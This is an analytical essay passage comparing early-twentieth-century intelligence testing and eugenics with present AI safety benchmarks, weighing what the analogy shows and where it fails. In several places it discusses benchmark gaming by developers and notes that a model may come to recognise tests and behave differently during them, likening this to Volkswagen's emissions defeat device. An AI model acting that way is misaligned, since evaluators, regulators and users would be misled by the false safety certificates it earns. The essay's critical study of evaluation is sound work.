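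There is even stronger evidence that the proxy was weakest where decisions were hardest. Fernald found the tests much less effective for slight defects than for pronounced ones, and Wallin's farmers were wrongly classed as feeble-minded. However, nearly every test with a cut-off has this weakness, including driving tests, which few people want to abolish. It is a strong objection to using a score only if many cases lie near the cut-off and mistakes about them are serious.

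Safety benchmarks are also unreliable in the middle of the range, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found when they changed the prompts and scorers. But high benchmark scores can be misleading too, which was much less of a problem with the Binet scale. An examiner had little reason to fear that a child with an excellent score was feeble-minded, whereas an AI system with an almost perfect score may still do serious damage during a long task with tools if the benchmark tested only single replies.

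Institutions often reached their decisions in other ways and cited scores to support them, so the claim that they acted on the score needs the most correction. Indiana was sterilising people before anyone in America used the Binet scale, and Alberta's training school had confined Leilani Muir for two years before anyone tested her.

The corrected claim fits AI at least as well as the original. A company that has already decided to release a model has good reason to quote a high safety score. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical result into public evidence of qualities such as reasoning or safety. A score used this way can make a bad decision harder to challenge, much as Carrie Buck's mental age did, even if it did not cause the decision.

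Few organisations certify AI systems by a single score, so the comparison applies to fewer cases than some critics suggest. Bean and colleagues note that policy and regulatory frameworks increasingly refer to benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it sets no passing score. Branford and Kraft overstate the law when they write that it requires these systems to undergo benchmarking of all three qualities and that the results decide whether they may enter the market. The comparison applies mainly to buyers, advertisers, journalists and officials who treat a published average as a certificate.

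With these corrections, the premises support the conclusion, but only weakly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, an idea can be plausible because it is fairly probable or because there are enough grounds to investigate it. Goddard's history makes the conclusion plausible only in the second sense. Showing whether a particular benchmark misleads people requires evidence about that benchmark.

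### Who has compared intelligence tests with AI benchmarks

The most direct comparison is *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023), which discusses machine learning benchmarks in general, not safety benchmarks, and focuses on the role of values. It describes intelligence as a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how that person tends to act and also expresses approval. The paper argues that values enter both IQ tests and benchmarks in three ways.

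IQ tests and AI benchmarks both depend on a choice of tasks. An IQ test may contain up to 15 kinds of task, from vocabulary to visual puzzles, and somebody has to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count. The makers of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, made similar decisions when they chose eight tasks and averaged the results. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that no such choice is neutral, because it depends on what people want from a person or a machine.

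Values also affect which evidence of validity a tester looks for. Intelligence researchers check whether IQ predicts school results, jobs and health because people care about those outcomes. Machine-learning researchers often test a model on examples held back from the dataset they trained it on. A good result shows that the model can handle similar examples, and a researcher who stops there has chosen not to check how it performs in other settings.

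The third is *path dependence*, in which early choices become hard to reverse. If a school gives fewer resources to pupils with low scores, those pupils may do worse later, and the test will seem to have predicted it. In machine learning, money and researchers go to the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks. Other kinds then fall further behind, partly because few people work on them.

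The point about tasks applies readily to safety, which is also a thick concept. China's standard treats inciting people to overthrow the state as a safety issue, and HarmBench includes requests for song lyrics. Path dependence applies less well. A child with a low score might get less teaching, but a model with a low safety score usually gets more training. Research may still be path-dependent, since harms that no benchmark covers can easily get less attention.

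Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li do not claim that benchmarks are eugenic. They note an important difference, that intelligence research, unlike benchmarking, asks about hereditary and environmental causes. They want benchmark makers to document the values behind their choices and conference reviewers to examine those values. They still allow for neutrality, in that values may help decide what to measure but only evidence should then decide the result. However, their approach does not show which of two benchmarks is better. They praise HELM, the Stanford project that includes HELM Safety, for discussing its choice of tasks openly, but a benchmark maker can be open about values and still produce an average that mixes refusal with memory.

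*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) is about the history of the concept of intelligence, not about benchmarks. Aristotle argued that people who possess reason are by nature fit to rule, and European colonisers later used similar arguments to justify taking other people's land. Galton gave the ranking of people by intelligence a scientific form, and intelligence tests became the eugenicists' main tool for deciding who should have children. Cave thinks this history still affects ideas about AI. For instance, he connects the fear that superintelligent machines will enslave people with the old belief that the cleverer party is entitled to rule.

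Cave offers this as a hypothesis, and the origin of a fear does not show whether it is justified. He also repeats the claim, which has little support in the congressional record, that the Army tests contributed to stricter immigration laws. But he limits what he concludes from the history, writing that it "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he does not ask anyone to give up the word "intelligence". His paper gives good reason to be wary of calling a machine intelligent, but it has little bearing on whether a refusal rate measures safety.

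*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) extends Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's earlier comparison to definitions of artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most tasks. The paper recalls an old complaint that researchers check intelligence tests only against each other. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test". A score could be treated as only shorthand for a set of results, implying nothing about a hidden ability, and the makers of HELM Safety take a similar position on their average. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that definitions of general intelligence that began as neutral shorthand ended up including judgements about what is worth building. Readers of a safety average can make a similar mistake by concluding that a system is safe because it scores 0.98.

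The essayist Watters makes a much stronger claim in *Intelligence Testing Regimes and Theatrics*, that anyone who invokes "intelligence" is part of the legacy of intelligence testing. She also takes the rebranding of educational software as "artificial intelligence" as a sign that the industry has embraced race science. But a company may rename its product just to attract customers, and the origin of a word does not determine how people use it now. By contrast, a book chapter on the website of Riot IQ, which sells an intelligence test, acknowledges an ugly history but says that the past does not bind the present. That is reasonable, although the company has a commercial interest in this view.

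Some researchers find encouragement in the same history. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo recalls that psychologists once had to measure traits that seemed unmeasurable, and recommends their methods to AI evaluators. The article also uses their term *jingle fallacy* for treating two different things as one because they share a name. Two benchmarks labelled "privacy" that rank models quite differently may be an example. Stewart's team had already used item response theory, also from psychology, to study HarmBench.

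Evaluators can apply psychometric methods to AI without reusing tests designed for humans. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a chatbot an IQ test with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) likewise warns that human tests may be neither reliable nor valid for AI, and recommends using psychometric principles to build new ones.

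Sühr and colleagues base their argument on *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Goddard had no evidence that the Binet scale met this condition for immigrants at Ellis Island, and HarmBench may not meet it for models from different companies.

The comparison between Goddard's classification and safety scores concerns two ways of using a score, so it does not assume that people and AI systems have the same traits. Sühr and colleagues also defend using benchmarks to rank models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. However, this stability depends on training the models on the same data, which the makers of commercial chatbots do not do.

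### What differs, and how much it matters

A comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that the differences were often informative, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The differences between Goddard's classification and a safety certificate also affect the lesson in different ways.

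Eugenicists treated test scores as evidence of human worth. In an extract from *The Genetic Lottery*, the psychologist Harden (2021) writes that people deliberately created and spread the idea that scores divide superior persons from inferior ones. Nobody offers a safety benchmark as a measure of inherited worth, so Goddard's steps from grade to heredity and from heredity to unfitness have no counterpart in AI certification. Anyone who suggests otherwise is using the horror of those steps to condemn benchmarks. The comparison therefore covers only the steps from score to label and from label to predicted conduct. The lesson about these two steps still applies, because Wallin's farmers refuted the label without any evidence about heredity.

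Goddard's subjects had rights and bore the harm of a mistake themselves, while an unsafe AI system mostly harms other people, so the burden of proof should be different. Wallin's presumption of competence protected people's liberty. A chatbot has no liberty to lose, so an official may keep it off the market on evidence much too weak to justify confining a person. Such caution might deprive patients of a useful medical tool, but societies already accept similar losses when they test new drugs.

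The typical mistake also goes in the other direction. Goddard's condemned a person, whereas a false certificate clears a product. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an example. If a test finds little sexism in a language model that is in fact biased, a company may deploy the model and so amplify discrimination. This might seem to reverse the lesson, but Goddard's mistake and the false certificate both rely on the result that is easier to explain away:

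| Result | What else could explain it | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| High Binet score | Very little | Treating the person as normal |
| Low Binet score | Little schooling, another language, illness, fear | Supporting confinement |
| Many unsafe answers | A scorer that is too strict | Holding back or retraining the model |
| Almost no unsafe answers | Memorised prompts, a recognised test, easy questions, lack of ability | Supporting a claim of safety |

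A child who counts backwards has shown that he can, but a child who fails may be frightened or new to the language. Similarly, a model that gives working instructions for a bomb has shown that it can, but a model that refuses may have memorised the prompt and might answer if the user reworded it. The cases differ, however, because a wrongly cleared product can fail in front of its users, whereas a wrongly confined person can seldom prove the institution wrong. Regulators can therefore discover false certificates more easily than Goddard could discover false diagnoses, though often only after some damage.

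Goddard's subjects had no control over the test, but developers often choose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish. Branford and Kraft describe two cases. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's benchmark results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. The two organizations kept their partnership secret until o3 was announced, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems.

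The FrontierMath case does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement, and both cases concern ability, not safety. But they strengthen the lesson by showing how much influence a developer can have over its own scores, whereas an immigrant at Ellis Island could not take the test five times and submit the best result.

Branford and Kraft also argue that users of AI systems are powerless in Iris Marion Young's sense, because they depend on benchmark scores they cannot check or contest. Young, a political philosopher, counted powerlessness among the forms of oppression. "Oppression" is a strong word for this, and a large buyer can run its own tests. Their argument still improves the comparison, because the people most like Goddard's subjects are the users, who bear the harm and have no say in the test.

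A company can withdraw or retrain a chatbot, but no court could undo Leilani Muir's sterilisation. This difference weakens the lesson, because a provisional certificate can be reasonable if a system has few users and someone is watching for problems. Binet took a similar view of trying a child in a smaller class. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, and withdrawing a model does not restore any files it deleted. Retraining also changes the system, so the old score may no longer apply. A mistaken certificate covers every copy of the system, whereas a mistaken diagnosis affected one person and their family. Reynolds warns that one unsupported step in the reasoning can therefore cause the same failure in many places.

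Another difference is that human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who can pass a law exam can usually follow a simple instruction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI system is much more likely than a person to excel on an IQ test and then fail in real settings, partly because its training data may resemble the test. If the same is true of safety tests, a good score is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person.

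Evaluators can run experiments on a model that no psychologist could run on a child. Sühr and colleagues point out that evaluators can reorder the answer choices in a question and ask the same model again, or give several models the same extra training before testing them. AI evaluators therefore have less excuse than Goddard had for not knowing what their scores mean.

### Objections to making the comparison

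Some people may feel that discussing Leilani Muir in the same argument as a chatbot's benchmark score insults her. This is a fair complaint about writers who mention eugenics to make AI companies look sinister. No misread benchmark is known to have caused harm comparable to compulsory sterilisation.

The best reply is that the comparison concerns a way of reasoning, not the size of the wrong or the motives behind it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction when it cites tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented important data but says it is not suggesting that AI companies share their motives. Anyone who uses Goddard's history should be equally explicit. Even then, some readers will remember only that someone compared AI testing to eugenics, so a less painful example is preferable wherever it makes the point equally well.

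Vehicle emissions tests may be a better comparison than Goddard's classification for warning about developers who game their tests. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. As with AI, the test was used to certify a product, the maker controlled how the product behaved during the test, other people bore the harm, and the company could recall the cars.

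In the Volkswagen case, regulators knew what they wanted to measure. Nitrogen oxides have a definite mass, and researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to find that the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Union later added road tests. No instrument can measure a chatbot's safety in this way, because people first have to agree on what counts as harm and how much each kind matters. Goddard faced a more similar problem when he tried to turn "ordinary prudence" into a mental age of twelve. Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote software that treated tests differently, whereas a model may come to do so without anyone intending it.

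*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) compares Binet and Simon's approach with routine software tests, such as checking that an update has not made a program worse. It also mentions a test on the two times table, which every pupil should pass. A saturated safety benchmark is similarly useful for detecting when an update has made a model less safe.

A further objection is that the argument about validity needs no history. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) makes such an argument using the International Mathematical Olympiad. It examines whether solving the competition's problems shows that a model can reason, whether the problems cover all that reasoning involves, and whether success on them predicts success at other tasks. Reynolds's argument doesn't rely on eugenics either. The objection is logically correct, since Goddard's mistakes have no effect on how much the scores from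 two privacy benchmarks disagree.

Theory can explain why a score does not support a decision, but the history is better evidence of whether officials will listen. By 1928 Binet, Wallin and finally Goddard himself had all questioned basing such decisions on the scores, yet Alberta passed its sterilisation law that year and used it until 1972. A benchmark maker who prints a disclaimer beside an average therefore has reason to doubt that it will be enough to prevent misuse.

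This evidence comes from a case that people remember because it went badly. Britain had the same tests but no compulsory sterilisation. To estimate how often institutions misuse scores, a historian would also have to count the ordinary tests that work roughly as expected, such as eye tests for drivers.
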